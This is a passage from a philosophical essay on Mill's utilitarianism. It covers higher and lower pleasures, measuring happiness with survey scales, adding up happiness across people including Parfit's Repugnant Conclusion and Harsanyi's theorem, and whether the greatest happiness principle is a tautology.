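Beaumont uses this to defend Mill against the objection about desserts. He suggests that Mill is ranking whole ways of living, which Mill calls "modes of existence", rather than single activities. A person who puts down her book to eat a pudding is still living the life of someone who can read, and enjoys the pudding as such a person does. She would lose the higher pleasure only if she lost the ability to read. Mill's claim is much easier to believe on this reading, and his examples support it.

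It helps Anna less, though. Her neighbours will remain the same sort of people whichever option she chooses. Unless the reading room would teach people to read who would otherwise never learn, she is comparing activities within one way of living, and to do that she needs a weight that Mill does not give her.

#### Small steps

Absolute priority is hard to reconcile with the fact that pleasures differ by degrees. Saunders suggests that chess is higher than draughts, which is higher than the children's game of push-pin, and that philosophy may be higher than poetry. If we add enough games in between, each seems only a little worse than the one before. It is unclear whether a long series of such small steps can lead from one pleasure to another so much lower that no amount of it could equal the first.

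Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Millian Superiorities*, distinguish two strengths of superiority. One pleasure is strongly superior to another if any amount of it, however small, is better than any amount of the other. It is weakly superior if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other. They show that the top of a series of pleasures can be strongly superior to the bottom even if no pleasure is strongly superior to the next one down, but at least one must then be weakly superior to the next.

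Suppose no pleasure in the series were even weakly superior to the next. Then enough draughts could match any amount of chess, enough of the next game could match that amount of draughts, and so on down to push-pin. Enough push-pin could then match any amount of chess, so chess would not be superior to it. Anyone who gives chess absolute priority over push-pin must accept that, somewhere between them, there are two games that seem almost equally good, yet some amount of one is better than any amount of the other. This view is consistent, but it is hard to say which two games these would be.

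### People who know both and choose the lower

Many people who enjoy poetry spend their evenings on something else, and Mill has two replies. The first is weakness of will. People eat things they know will make them ill, even though they know that health is the greater good, so what they choose in the moment may not be what they prefer on reflection. This is a fair answer to anyone who takes each evening of television as evidence that the viewer prefers it to Shakespeare.

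The second reply concerns people who give up higher pleasures for good. Many start out with enthusiasm for everything noble and become lazy and selfish as they get older. Mill believes that by the time they devote themselves to lower pleasures, they can no longer enjoy the higher ones. He calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant", and says people lose it if their work and company give them no chance to use it. Because such people can now enjoy only lower pleasures, they haven't chosen them by comparing the two kinds, and they are no longer competent to judge between them.

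People surely do lose the capacity for higher pleasures. Someone who worked twelve hours a day in a Victorian mill may have had neither the time nor the energy to keep up an interest in poetry. But if we defend Mill's test by treating a person's preference for lower pleasures as evidence that she has lost this capacity, no possible judge could ever vote for the lower pleasure, and the remaining judges' agreement would not support Mill's view. We need to check the capacity separately, for example by seeing whether a person can still follow a difficult poem and enjoys reading it. Some people would probably pass and still prefer the funfair. Mill is a little guarded here, saying only that "it may be questioned" whether anyone equally open to both kinds of pleasure has ever calmly preferred the lower.

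Mill's judges must be equally open to both pleasures, so a scholar who finds funfairs noisy and vulgar is no more competent to compare them with poetry than a showman who has never finished a poem. Socrates has never been a fool or a pig, so he knows only what their pleasures are like for him. This weakens Mill's claim that Socrates knows both sides of the question while the fool knows only one. The test works best for two pleasures that the same person can have in the same week, and worst for comparisons between whole lives, on which Mill relies most.

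### Is quality consistent with hedonism?

Many of Mill's critics thought that he had given up hedonism without noticing. Sidgwick (1907) puts the objection most clearly in *The Methods of Ethics*. He argues that we call all pleasures by the same name because they are all pleasant, so if pleasure is all we seek, we must always prefer the more pleasant one. Someone who prefers a less pleasant pleasure because it is nobler is seeking nobility as well. Mill had worked hard to refute the intuitionists, but Sidgwick calls his position "a perplexing mixture of Intuitionism and Hedonism".

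Sidgwick allows that a hedonist can loosely call some pleasures inferior because they come mixed with pain or lead to pain later. He also warns against confusing the intensity of a pleasure with the intensity of a sensation, since a subtle feeling can be more pleasant than a strong one. But he thinks all of these are differences in the amount of pleasure.

The Oxford philosopher F. H. Bradley objected that Mill had made it impossible to calculate total pleasure. Bradley argued that to weigh a small amount of a higher pleasure against a large amount of a lower one, "you must reduce the data to the same denomination" (quoted in Saunders), which Mill refused to do. G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), compared pleasure to colour. If colour were the only good thing, he argued, there could be no reason to prefer red to blue unless red were more of a colour.

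Sturgeon believes that Mill is a consistent hedonist, although he thinks hedonism is false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his answer, Mill uses "quantity" to mean only intensity and duration. How great a pleasure is depends on both its quantity and its quality, much as a field's area depends on both its length and its width. A pleasure of lower quantity can therefore be the greater one, just as a short, wide field can be larger than a long, narrow one. So a judge who chooses the higher pleasure is choosing more pleasure, which is the only thing a hedonist values.

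This answers Sidgwick's charge of inconsistency, because Mill can agree that we should always prefer the more pleasant pleasure. It also fits Mill's wording, since he says he is explaining what makes one pleasure more valuable than another "merely as a pleasure" and denies that people who choose the higher pleasures sacrifice any happiness. Bradley's objection is weaker still, because two things can be measured on a common scale without being amounts of the same ingredient. The judges' preferences could determine how much of one pleasure is worth a given amount of another.

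The defence does not explain why using one's intellect should make a pleasure greater when the pleasure is neither more intense nor longer, an objection Brink presses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He adds that the judges keep to their preference even when they know it will bring them "a greater amount of discontent", which is a strange description of people choosing what is most pleasant.

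T. H. Green, another Oxford critic, attacked Mill's explanation of why the judges choose as they do. Mill says their unwillingness to sink to a lower kind of life is best called "a sense of dignity". Green argued that people with a sense of dignity already think that one kind of life is worth more than another. They take pleasure in using their minds because they consider it valuable, so its value cannot come from the pleasure. Brink compares this with a question Socrates asks in Plato's *Euthyphro*, whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious or the acts are pious because the gods love them. If the gods have good reasons for loving these acts, the acts were already pious before the gods loved them.

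Mill has a possible reply. He offers dignity as one of several explanations of the preference, after pride and the love of liberty, power and excitement, and says that we may give "what explanation we please". He also calls the sense of dignity an essential part of the happiness of people who have it strongly. On this view, a person with a sense of dignity would be miserable as a fool, and that life would be worse for her because of her misery, whether or not she is right to care about dignity. This keeps Mill a hedonist but weakens his conclusion. The argument would show that a fool's life is bad for Socrates, but leave open whether it is bad for the fool.

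### Three accounts of happiness

Brink finds three separate accounts of happiness in Mill's remarks about the judges. The first is hedonism, the view that happiness consists in pleasure. The second is that happiness consists in getting what one wants, or what one would want if well informed. The third, which philosophers call perfectionism, is that happiness consists in using one's higher capacities, such as reasoning and making choices about one's own life.

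All three have some basis in the text. Mill defines happiness as pleasure at the start of the chapter. A few paragraphs later he treats the preferences of informed judges as final, and these judges prefer a "manner of existence which employs their higher faculties".

These accounts of happiness can imply different choices. The American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as seeming to write a great novel while you floated in a tank. If happiness is a pleasant state of mind, you should plug in, as long as the machine is reliable. If happiness is getting what you want, you should not, because you want to write a novel and the machine only makes you believe that you have. If happiness is using your capacities, the answer depends on how much real thinking you would do in the tank.

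These accounts of well-being also give different results in Anna's case. Her figures measure pleasure, and they favor the funfair unless the quality of the pleasures changes the result. If satisfied preferences count, her dead friend's wish for a reading room may matter again, because a wish can come true even if the person who had it will never know. That would be a reason for the reading room that a hedonist must leave out. If the use of higher capacities is what matters, 20 people reading poems seriously might well outweigh 500 people on merry-go-rounds, though that account has no units either.

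Brink favours the third account because he thinks it makes the best sense of everything Mill says. He reads the judges' preferences as evidence of what is good, not as what makes it good, and he takes the higher pleasures to be activities such as reading poetry, not the feelings they cause. He finds support in *On Liberty* (1859), where Mill bases his argument on utility "grounded on the permanent interests of man as a progressive being". Mill also says there that someone who lets other people plan his life needs only an ape's ability to imitate, while someone who plans it for himself uses all his faculties. This can hardly be a point about pleasant sensations alone.

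Saunders also thinks that Mill's pleasures are activities, but he still regards Mill as a hedonist. He points out that Mill calls music a pleasure, and that Plato and Aristotle, whom Mill had read since childhood, used the Greek word for pleasure in this way. Crisp prefers to read Mill as talking about experiences, because Mill constantly pairs pleasures with pains, and we don't call activities such as housework pains, even though we might call punting a pleasure.

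Brink admits that his reading makes Mill's definition of happiness misleading. Mill wrote that happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain, and that no further explanation would affect this. It seems more likely that Mill meant what he wrote, and believed that a life of thought and choice is the most enjoyable for anyone able to lead it. If so, he would have expected the same lives to count as best on all three accounts, and would have felt little need to choose between the accounts. Where they differ, as they do about the machine and Anna's friend, he leaves the choice to his readers.

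### Units and scales since Mill

Twenty years after *Utilitarianism*, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit of pleasure in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). His unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and he assumed that all such increases are equal. He imagined a perfect instrument, which he called a hedonimeter, that would record the intensity of a person's pleasure from moment to moment. If we plot the readings against time, the area under the curve is the person's total happiness. This would give Bentham the unit he lacked, but the assumption of equality is doubtful. The smallest noticeable relief from a toothache and the smallest noticeable improvement in a good mood may not be equally worth having, even though they are equally hard to detect.

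Modern researchers usually just ask people. Since 2011, Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile they find the things they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. These questions match Mill's three accounts surprisingly well. The questions about yesterday are about pleasure and pain, the one about satisfaction is close to asking whether people have what they want, and the one about worthwhile activities is at least loosely related to the third account. The same person can give a high score on one question and a low score on another.

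When we average such scores, we assume that the steps on the scale are equal. Suppose you rate both days of a trip to the coast at 5, and the two days of a trip to the mountains at 2 and 7. The coast has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if each step up the scale is a bigger improvement than the one before, so that your real happiness is the square of your score, the coast averages 25 and the mountains (4 + 49) ÷ 2 = 26.5. The four days are in the same order either way, so we can't tell from your ratings which trip was happier on average.

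Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that this is a serious problem for comparisons between groups. Many surveys offer only a few answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and then estimate its average. Bond and Lang proved that some way of stretching the scale will reverse which group has the higher average, unless the spread of happiness is exactly the same in both groups.

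If we stretch the scale exponentially, a group with average m and variance v has a new average of e raised to the power m + v/2. Suppose one group has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has an average of 0.8 and a variance of 2. The first is happier on the original scale, but on the stretched scale it averages about 4.5 and the second about 6. Bond and Lang applied this kind of transformation to nine prominent areas of happiness research and could reverse the standard findings in all of them.

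In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald replied with evidence about behaviour. They used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia, with about 700,000 observations in all, to see what people did after giving a score. People who gave low scores to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave, and people who gave low scores to their health were more likely to end up in hospital. A single score predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts about the person. The relationship was also close to a straight line, so a one-point change made about as much difference to behaviour near the bottom of the scale as near the top.

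That makes the more extreme ways of stretching the scale look less plausible, because it would be odd for feelings to rise exponentially while the behaviour they cause changed at a steady rate. But it does not refute Bond and Lang, because the straight line shows only that each step on the scale changes the chance of quitting a job by the same amount. Those steps are equal in happiness only if the urge to quit is proportional to unhappiness.

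Another reply uses the time people take to answer. In *Happy Times* (2023), Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer reasoned that people answer more slowly when their feelings lie close to the border between two answers. Response times can then provide information about how happy people are within each category, which the answers alone cannot. In an online survey experiment, they rejected the usual assumptions about how happiness is distributed in some cases, but found that conventional methods still mostly got the direction of the results right.

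These scales could settle some claims that Mill made without evidence. He says that when people in fairly fortunate outward circumstances find life unsatisfying, the main cause is selfishness and the next is lack of mental cultivation. Researchers could check this by comparing the scores of people who differ in selfishness or mental cultivation but are otherwise alike. Scores can also help answer Mill's question about quantity, at least when the same person rates two experiences soon after having them.

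Questionnaires are much less useful for measuring the quality of pleasure. Mill distinguishes happiness from contentment, and says that a being with low capacities is the most likely to be fully satisfied. A satisfied fool would tick 9 and a dissatisfied Socrates might tick 4, but Mill would still say that Socrates is happier. To test that claim, a researcher would have to find people who know both kinds of pleasure and ask which they would give up. If everyone at the funfair and in the reading room ticked 8 on Anna's questionnaire, she would have learned something about how much they enjoyed themselves, but she would not yet have carried out Mill's test.

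## How the happiness of different people is added up

Suppose Anna has carried out Mill's test and knows how much each reader and visitor would enjoy what she builds. She still has to combine the results for 520 people. So far we have added them up, which takes several decisions for granted, and Mill defends only some of them.

### Whose happiness counts

Mill's demand for impartiality means that Anna may not give her own pleasure extra weight. He also wants the best kind of existence not only for all mankind but, "so far as the nature of things admits", for "the whole sentient creation", meaning every creature that can feel. In his review of Whewell, he had staked his whole principle on the judgment that a practice is immoral if it causes animals more pain than it gives people pleasure.

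This could change Anna's choice. If the funfair used ten donkeys for rides and each suffered 45 units of pain, the funfair's total would fall from 1,000 to 550, which is 50 less than the reading room's.

Sidgwick agrees that it would be arbitrary to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being. He admits that comparisons between our feelings and an animal's are very obscure, but replies that everyone who gives animal suffering any weight has the same difficulty. He also counts people who are not yet born, because the time when someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. Sidgwick has an easier task than Mill because he distinguishes pleasures only by amount. Mill ranks a pig's pleasures below a human being's in quality, but says little about whether a pig's pain matters less too.

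### The truths of arithmetic

In the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill says that his principle has no rational meaning unless one person's happiness counts for exactly as much as an equal amount of another's. He sums this up in what he calls Bentham's dictum, "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". According to Guidi's *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one*, the only similar wording in Bentham's works is in a book on judicial evidence that the young Mill edited.

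Guidi finds two ideas in the dictum. The first is anonymity, the idea that it makes no difference who has the happiness. If three people have 1, 2 and 9 units, that is just as good as their having 9, 1 and 2. The second is equal weight, the idea that a unit counts the same however happy the person who gets it already is. Raising someone from 1 to 2 is therefore as good as raising someone from 8 to 9. Someone who judged every society only by its least happy member would accept anonymity but not equal weight, because she would treat everyone alike but see no value in an extra unit for the happiest.

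Mill also wanted equal weight, as his footnote to the dictum shows. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had argued in *Social Statics* (1851) that utility cannot be a sufficient guide to right, because it presupposes that everybody has an equal right to happiness. Mill answered that it requires only that "equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable", whoever feels them, and that this is the principle of utility itself, not a premise behind it. If there is any prior principle, he wrote, it is that "the truths of arithmetic are applicable to the valuation of happiness", as they are to all other measurable quantities. Spencer protested privately that he was not an opponent of utilitarianism and regarded happiness as the ultimate end. He thought we should work out from the laws of life what produces happiness, which is a separate question from the one in Mill's note.

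Mill assumes that the happiness of different people can be added together, which arithmetic alone cannot establish. Some measurable quantities do not add up when combined. For example, pouring together two cups of tea at 40 degrees does not make a pot at 80. Mill needs happiness to add up across people as weight does, both here and when he argues from each person's happiness to the happiness of all. Bentham had doubts about this. In a passage that Binmore (2009) uses as an epigraph in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Bentham says that one man's happiness will never be another's, and that we might as well try to add "20 apples to 20 pears". But he accepted the addition as a postulate, because political reasoning would come to a stop without it.

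If happiness adds up across people, one person's gain can make up for another's loss. John Charvet (2019), in *Individualist and Totalizing Ethical Thinking in Mill's Utilitarianism*, objects that this treats separate people as parts of one composite person. I may reasonably put up with a painful hour at the dentist for my own later comfort, but it is less clear that my pain is worthwhile if the comfort is yours. As an example of where this can lead, Charvet cites the later utilitarian Hastings Rashdall, who thought that the higher life of a small number of white men might justify sacrificing the lower well-being of countless Chinese or Africans. Charvet says Mill escaped this conclusion because he believed that everyone could share in the higher life. That belief is about people's abilities and does not follow from adding up their happiness.

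Immediately after the dictum, Mill says that everybody has an equal claim to happiness and to the means of happiness, except where the conditions of human life and the general interest limit it. Charvet thinks Mill has confused a claim about amounts of happiness, wherever they occur, with a claim about the rights of separate people. Sidgwick's reading avoids this confusion by treating the dictum as a rule for counting happiness rather than distributing it. Mill's exception for the general interest suggests that he would have agreed with Sidgwick. If so, the equal claim is a presumption that a larger total of happiness can override, and is much weaker than the right Spencer had in mind.

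### The greatest number

Bentham's phrase "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" names two quantities, the amount of happiness and the number of people who enjoy it, and the option that maximizes one may not maximize the other. Bentham came to see this as a danger. In 1829 he imagined 4,001 equally happy people, and asked what would happen if 2,001 of them took the happiness of the other 2,000 and divided it among themselves. The majority would gain, but he thought total happiness would fall sharply. He advised dropping the words "of the greatest number", and Sidgwick followed his advice.

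Levy and Peart's example of three people shows the same conflict. A distribution of 1, 2 and 9 has a larger total than one of 2, 3 and 4, but two of the three people are better off with the second. The maximising language of *Utilitarianism* counts against Levy and Peart's belief that Mill would side with the majority.

Eggleston cites two remarks from Mill's other writings. In 1824, Mill mocked people who would rather let a thousand individuals suffer one degree of pain each than let one individual suffer two. He was plainly adding up pains, but the example fits both the total and the majority view, since sparing the thousand is better on both counts. In a letter of about 1847, he wrote that he looked on inequality "as in itself always an evil". This helps Levy and Peart more, because the gap between the happiest and the least happy person is 2 units in one outcome and 8 in the other. However,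 as Eggleston notes, Mill was discussing inequality between classes, not inequality of happiness. A strict hedonist could not accept the remark literally anyway, since he believes only pain is bad in itself. Mill may have meant that class inequality always makes people resentful or servile, but the units already include any unhappiness this causes, and the unequal outcome still has more units.

Levy and Peart's appeal to the majority also has consequences that Mill would hardly have welcomed. It would favour 2, 3 and 4 even if the third person would get 9,000 units instead of 9 under the alternative. It can also fail to settle on any distribution. If three people could have 1, 2 and 3 units, or 2, 3 and 1, or 3, 1 and 2, a majority will prefer the second distribution to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. Mill himself warned against the tyranny of the majority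 in *On Liberty*.

A better argument for 2, 3 and 4 is that an extra unit of happiness matters more when it goes to someone who has little than to someone who has plenty. Philosophers now call this view prioritarianism. Mill rules it out in his reply to Spencer, where he says that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable.

### Sharing out money

Even someone who cares only about total happiness may have reason to share money equally. Bentham argued that a richer person is usually happier than a poorer one, but not in proportion to their wealth. Suppose a person's happiness is the square root of his income in pounds, so that £100 gives 10 units and £400 gives 20. Two people with these incomes have 30 units in total. If they shared the £500 equally, each would have about 15.8 units, for a total of about 31.6.

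Bentham put the security of property before equality, so he did not conclude that governments should make everyone's wealth equal. He reasoned, as Guidi explains, that people who lose wealth also suffer from disappointed expectations, that others become afraid of losing theirs, and that this fear discourages work.

The case for equal shares also assumes that everyone gets the same happiness from the same income. Bentham admitted that he could not prove this, but thought no other general assumption would come closer to the truth. Edgeworth rejected it. In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), he looked for the distribution of means and labour that would produce the greatest possible happiness, and he believed that some people have more capacity for happiness than others. Suppose the man with £400 gets twice as much happiness as the other from any given income. The original division is then the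 best possible one, with 10 + 40 = 50 units, against about 47.4 from equal shares. *Darwin and Happiness* (Peart and Levy, 2005) contrasts this hierarchy with the more egalitarian utilitarianism of Mill and Spencer. The contrast comes from what each of them believed about people, since Edgeworth added up happiness just as Mill did.

Sidgwick gave the equal distribution of happiness a role of its own, but only as a tie-breaker. He noticed that the principle of utility provides no way to choose between two distributions with the same total. He proposed choosing the more equal one, because we should treat people alike unless we have a reason not to. He would therefore prefer giving three people 4 units of happiness each to giving them 1, 2 and 9. Since our estimates are rough, he expected apparent ties to be fairly common. Still, if the happiest person had 9.1 units instead of 9, Sidgwick would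 have to choose the unequal distribution. It is odd that equality should matter in a tie but never enough to outweigh a tenth of a unit.

### Total or average

As long as the number of people stays the same, the option with the highest total also has the highest average. This holds in Anna's case if she averages over the whole town, not just the people who use what she builds. If the 20 readers and 500 visitors are the entire population, the funfair gives an average of about 1.9 units and the reading room about 1.2.

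Total and average happiness can rank outcomes differently when a choice affects how many people will exist. A population of 100 people with 10 units of happiness each has a total of 1,000 and an average of 10. A population of 150 people with 8 units each has a total of 1,200 and an average of 8. The larger population therefore has a higher total but a lower average.

Sidgwick chose the total, arguing that if happiness as a whole is the end, we should weigh what the extra people gain against what the others lose. In this example, the original 100 people lose 2 units each, or 200, and the 50 extra people have 8 each, or 400, so the larger population is better by 200. On this view, population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible. Sidgwick thought that nobody had formally noticed this question before, but Guidi finds that Bentham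 discussed the best population size in a manuscript from the time of the French Revolution, published only after Sidgwick's death.

Mill never chose between maximizing total happiness and maximizing average happiness. But in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) he wrote that he saw "very little reason for desiring" a great increase in population, even if it did no harm. Sidgwick, who favored maximizing the total, would probably have disagreed, because adding happy people can increase it.

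The British philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known objection to the total view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A population of 100 people with excellent lives, at 10 units of happiness each, has a total of 1,000 units. A population of 100,001 people whose lives are barely worth living, at a hundredth of a unit each, has a total of 1,000.01 units, so the total view implies that it is better. However good the lives in the smaller population are, some larger population of lives barely worth living will have a higher total and so count as better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

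The average view avoids it but has consequences that are at least as bad. If 100 people have 10 units each, adding someone with 9 lowers the average to 9.99. On this view, that is a change for the worse, though she has a very good life and nobody else loses anything. If 100 people live in torment at −10, adding someone at −9 raises the average to −9.99, so creating another tormented person is an improvement on this view. Parfit rejected both views and looked for a better theory, but never found one that satisfied him.

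Parfit later suggested that no amount of muzak and potatoes could make up for the loss of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. This is close to giving Mill's higher pleasures absolute priority. It would block the Repugnant Conclusion, but it would also raise the difficulty about small steps that any such priority faces.

### Comparing one person's pleasure with another's

These sums work only if a unit of pleasure is the same amount for everyone. Mill's competent judges cannot establish this, because each compares only pleasures she has felt herself. If Anna has underrated the readers' pleasure, and each would really get 60 units on the scale she uses for the visitors, the reading room has the larger total, 1,200 units to 1,000.

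The British economist Lionel Robbins made this problem famous in the 1930s. His paper *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938) tells of an official in India who tried to explain Bentham's system to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathize with the Brahmin, but could not see how to prove him wrong by the methods that settle other questions of fact.

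Robbins was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he considered this an ethical assumption that economics could not establish. The economist Murray Rothbard, in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), called this an "escape route" because it let economists go on comparing people much as before. Robbins did not conclude that comparisons of different people's satisfaction are meaningless, as an article in Mises Wire points out, though economists often say he did. He thought the dispute had very little practical importance.

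Mill claimed that people could use his principle to settle moral disagreements by looking at the facts. But if it is an ethical assumption that people have an equal capacity for happiness, Bentham and the Brahmin could agree on every observable fact and still disagree about what to do, much as two intuitionists could.

People compare each other's pleasures all the time. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Remarks on interpersonal utility theory* (1974), describes a family deciding which can of soup to open. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive, while Eve slightly prefers tomato soup and does not mind chowder. The whole family accepts that Adam cares more. It would be perverse to deny that they can know this, but they know it only roughly, even though they have lunch together every day.

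In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng proposes comparing people's happiness using Edgeworth's unit, the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. Suppose Adam can distinguish 20 levels of happiness between his worst lunch and his best, and Eve only 10. On this scale, the difference between the worst and best lunch is twice as large for Adam as for Eve. But Adam might just be better at noticing small differences, and we can't tell from this unit whether he is.

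### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published an argument for adding across people that starts from their preferences among gambles rather than from amounts of pleasure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown how to turn such preferences into numbers. Suppose your worst outcome scores 0 and your best scores 10. If you are indifferent between another outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst, that outcome scores 5. Economists call these scores "utilities", though they measure preference and not happiness in Mill's sense.

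Harsanyi made three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences among gambles are consistent enough to yield such scores.
- The moral ranking of gambles, which says which are better for society as a whole, is consistent in the same way.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, they are equally good.

He proved that the moral ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the individual scores:

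W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

Here W is the value of an outcome for society, each U is one person's score, and each a is the weight given to that score.

To see how the proof works, suppose a coin toss will give one of two people a score of 10 and the other 0. Each expects 5, so each is indifferent between the toss and a guaranteed 5 for both, and by the third assumption the two options are equally good. By the second assumption, the toss is worth the average of its two possible results. If the two people have equal weight, those results are equally good. Then 5 for each is no better than 10 for one and 0 for the other, so equality has no value of its own, as adding implies.

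This result is impressive because none of the assumptions involves adding. But critics have attacked the second assumption. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that if two people have an equal claim to something indivisible, tossing a coin for it is better than just giving it to one of them, because the toss gives both a fair chance. Harsanyi's assumptions imply that the two options are equally good.

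Amartya Sen objected that the scores need not measure anyone's well-being. Suppose Levy and Peart's three people are so cautious that a chance of doubling their happiness only just offsets an equal chance of halving it. For example, each would be indifferent between 2 units for certain and an even chance of 1 or 4. Their scores then rise with the logarithm of their happiness, and adding logarithms ranks outcomes the same way as multiplying the original amounts. Since 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 and 1 × 2 × 9 = 18, Harsanyi's formula with equal weights would rank 2, 3 and 4 higher, although 1, 2 and 9 contains more happiness. To get from Harsanyi's sum to Mill's, we must also assume that people take the risks that give them the most happiness on average.

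The theorem does not supply the weights either. We can double all of Adam's scores without changing anything he would choose, so we cannot tell from his choices alone how his scores compare with Eve's. As Jeffrey notes in *On interpersonal utility theory* (1971), the theory of personal preference does not depend on whether we can compare different people's scores.

Harsanyi knew that he needed such comparisons. He thought we make them by imagining ourselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes and upbringing, and that we may assume similar people have similar feelings. If two people behave alike in every observable way, he argued, we have no reason to suppose a hidden difference between them. This is a good answer to a Brahmin who claims ten times the happiness of an untouchable but shows no sign of it. It helps less when people behave differently, as the readers and the visitors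 to the funfair presumably would, because we then have to decide how much of the difference is a difference in happiness.

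## Whether the principle makes a claim or only defines words

Suppose Anna trusts her totals, 1,000 units for the funfair and 600 for the reading room, and concludes that she ought to build the funfair. If "ought" just means "would produce the most happiness", her conclusion only restates that the funfair has the higher total.

A tautology is a statement that is true by the meaning of its words alone, such as "All bachelors are unmarried". Nobody can dispute it, because it rules nothing out. Critics have suspected the greatest happiness principle of being a tautology because of the words "right" and "happiness". If "right" means "promotes happiness", the principle is only that acts that promote happiness promote happiness. And if "happiness" covers whatever anybody wants, Mill's claim that people want nothing but happiness is a tautology too.

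### Macaulay on "ought"

In 1829 the historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay attacked James Mill and the Benthamites in three articles for the *Edinburgh Review*, which appear in *The Miscellaneous Writings and Speeches of Lord Macaulay*. The younger Mill later wrote that the attack on his father gave him much to think about. The Benthamites' own journal, the *Westminster Review*, answered the first article, and its anonymous reviewer tried to explain what "ought" means. If the word means anything, he wrote, it "must have reference to some kind of interest or motives". Macaulay built his argument on this remark:

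1. To say that someone ought to do a thing is to say that it is in his interest.
2. A person's interest is the same as his greatest happiness.
3. So "he ought to do this" means "this would make him happiest".
4. According to the principle, mankind ought to act so as to produce their greatest happiness.
5. So the principle amounts to this: it is for mankind's greatest happiness to produce mankind's greatest happiness.

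In Macaulay's words, the Benthamites had discovered that "the greatest happiness is the greatest happiness".

The argument works if we treat mankind as one agent with one interest, but it gives a different result for individuals. According to the third step, "each person ought to promote the happiness of mankind" means "it is for each person's own greatest happiness to promote the happiness of mankind". This is a claim about the world rather than a tautology, and it looks false.

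Macaulay foresaw that the reviewer might try this defence. He argued that telling people to pursue their own happiness is superfluous, since everyone does so already, and that nobody can obey an instruction to pursue other people's happiness even when that reduces their own. In its next number the *Westminster Review* claimed that a person gets the most happiness in the long run by pursuing the happiness of all. This gave the principle some content, and Macaulay refuted it with a single counterexample. A thief is to hang in the morning, and a corrupt jailer tells him that the way out is clear and that his friends have booked him a passage to America. Society would be happier if the thief reported this to the head jailer, but it is hard to believe that the thief would be.

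Macaulay had at first taken the reviewer for Bentham. Before the second article came out, Bentham wrote to the newspapers that he had only supplied some notes on the principle. So the argument counts more surely against the reviewer than against Bentham, and it counts against John Stuart Mill only if he accepts the first premise.

He has good reason to reject it. Sidgwick examined a similar view, that "you ought to do this" means "you will suffer if you don't". He pointed out that we often tell a man both that he ought to do something and that he will suffer public disapproval if he doesn't, and we mean these as two separate claims. Religious believers make the same distinction. Someone who expects God to punish liars usually expects it partly because she thinks lying is wrong. If "wrong" just meant "God will punish it", her reason for the belief would be the belief itself.

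Mill also separates the question of motive from the question of what is right. In the third chapter of *Utilitarianism*, he imagines a man asking why he should promote the general happiness if his own happiness lies in something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Mill doesn't think this problem is special to utilitarians, since anyone who believes in duties to other people faces it. Macaulay could still complain that society needs "a new motive—not a new cant". That is a fair worry about whether the principle will change how anyone behaves, but people's failure to follow the principle would not make it a tautology.

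Macaulay more or less conceded this. He thought that "love your neighbour as yourself", read broadly, directs everyone to promote the greatest happiness of the greatest number, and he didn't consider it empty, because Christians add the prospect of reward in another life. If the same direction has content in Christian teaching, the problem must be the reviewer's theory of "ought".

### Sidgwick and Moore on "right"

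Bentham had a similar difficulty with "right". In a note to the first chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he calls the greatest happiness of everyone concerned the "right and proper" end of human action. Elsewhere in the chapter, he writes as if "right" only means "conducive to the general happiness". Sidgwick combined the two remarks and got the claim that taking the general happiness as your end is conducive to the general happiness. He wrote that this claim, "though not exactly a tautology, can hardly serve as the fundamental principle" of a moral system, and concluded that Bentham could not really have meant it.

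The claim that people who aim at the general happiness produce more of it is not exactly a tautology, because aiming at a thing is sometimes a poor way to get it. A host who spends the whole party checking that everybody is happy may spoil the party. How well the aim works is therefore a question of fact, but answering it would give no reason to adopt the aim in the first place.

Sidgwick accepted that "right" often means "suited to some purpose", as in the right key for a lock, but denied that it always does. People commonly hold that justice and truthfulness are right whatever their consequences, and they call certain purposes right, such as the good of society, without having a further purpose in mind. He concluded that the idea common to "right" and "ought" is too basic to define.

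In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore suggested that Bentham may really have made the mistake that Sidgwick thought too absurd to attribute to him. Moore called it the naturalistic fallacy. Roughly, it is the mistake of defining goodness as some other property, such as being pleasant or being desired. Moore held that goodness has no definition, because whatever property we choose, we can still sensibly ask whether the things that have it are good.

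Moore's case against Bentham depends on the order of the steps. A utilitarian may first claim that general happiness is the only good thing, and then define "right" as "conducive to what is good". It follows that right acts promote the general happiness, and Moore has no objection. But if she starts by defining "right" as "conducive to the general happiness", and concludes that the general happiness is the right end, she has proved nothing, because the same method would work for any end. If I define "right" as "conducive to the sale of umbrellas", it follows that the sale of umbrellas is the right end of human action.

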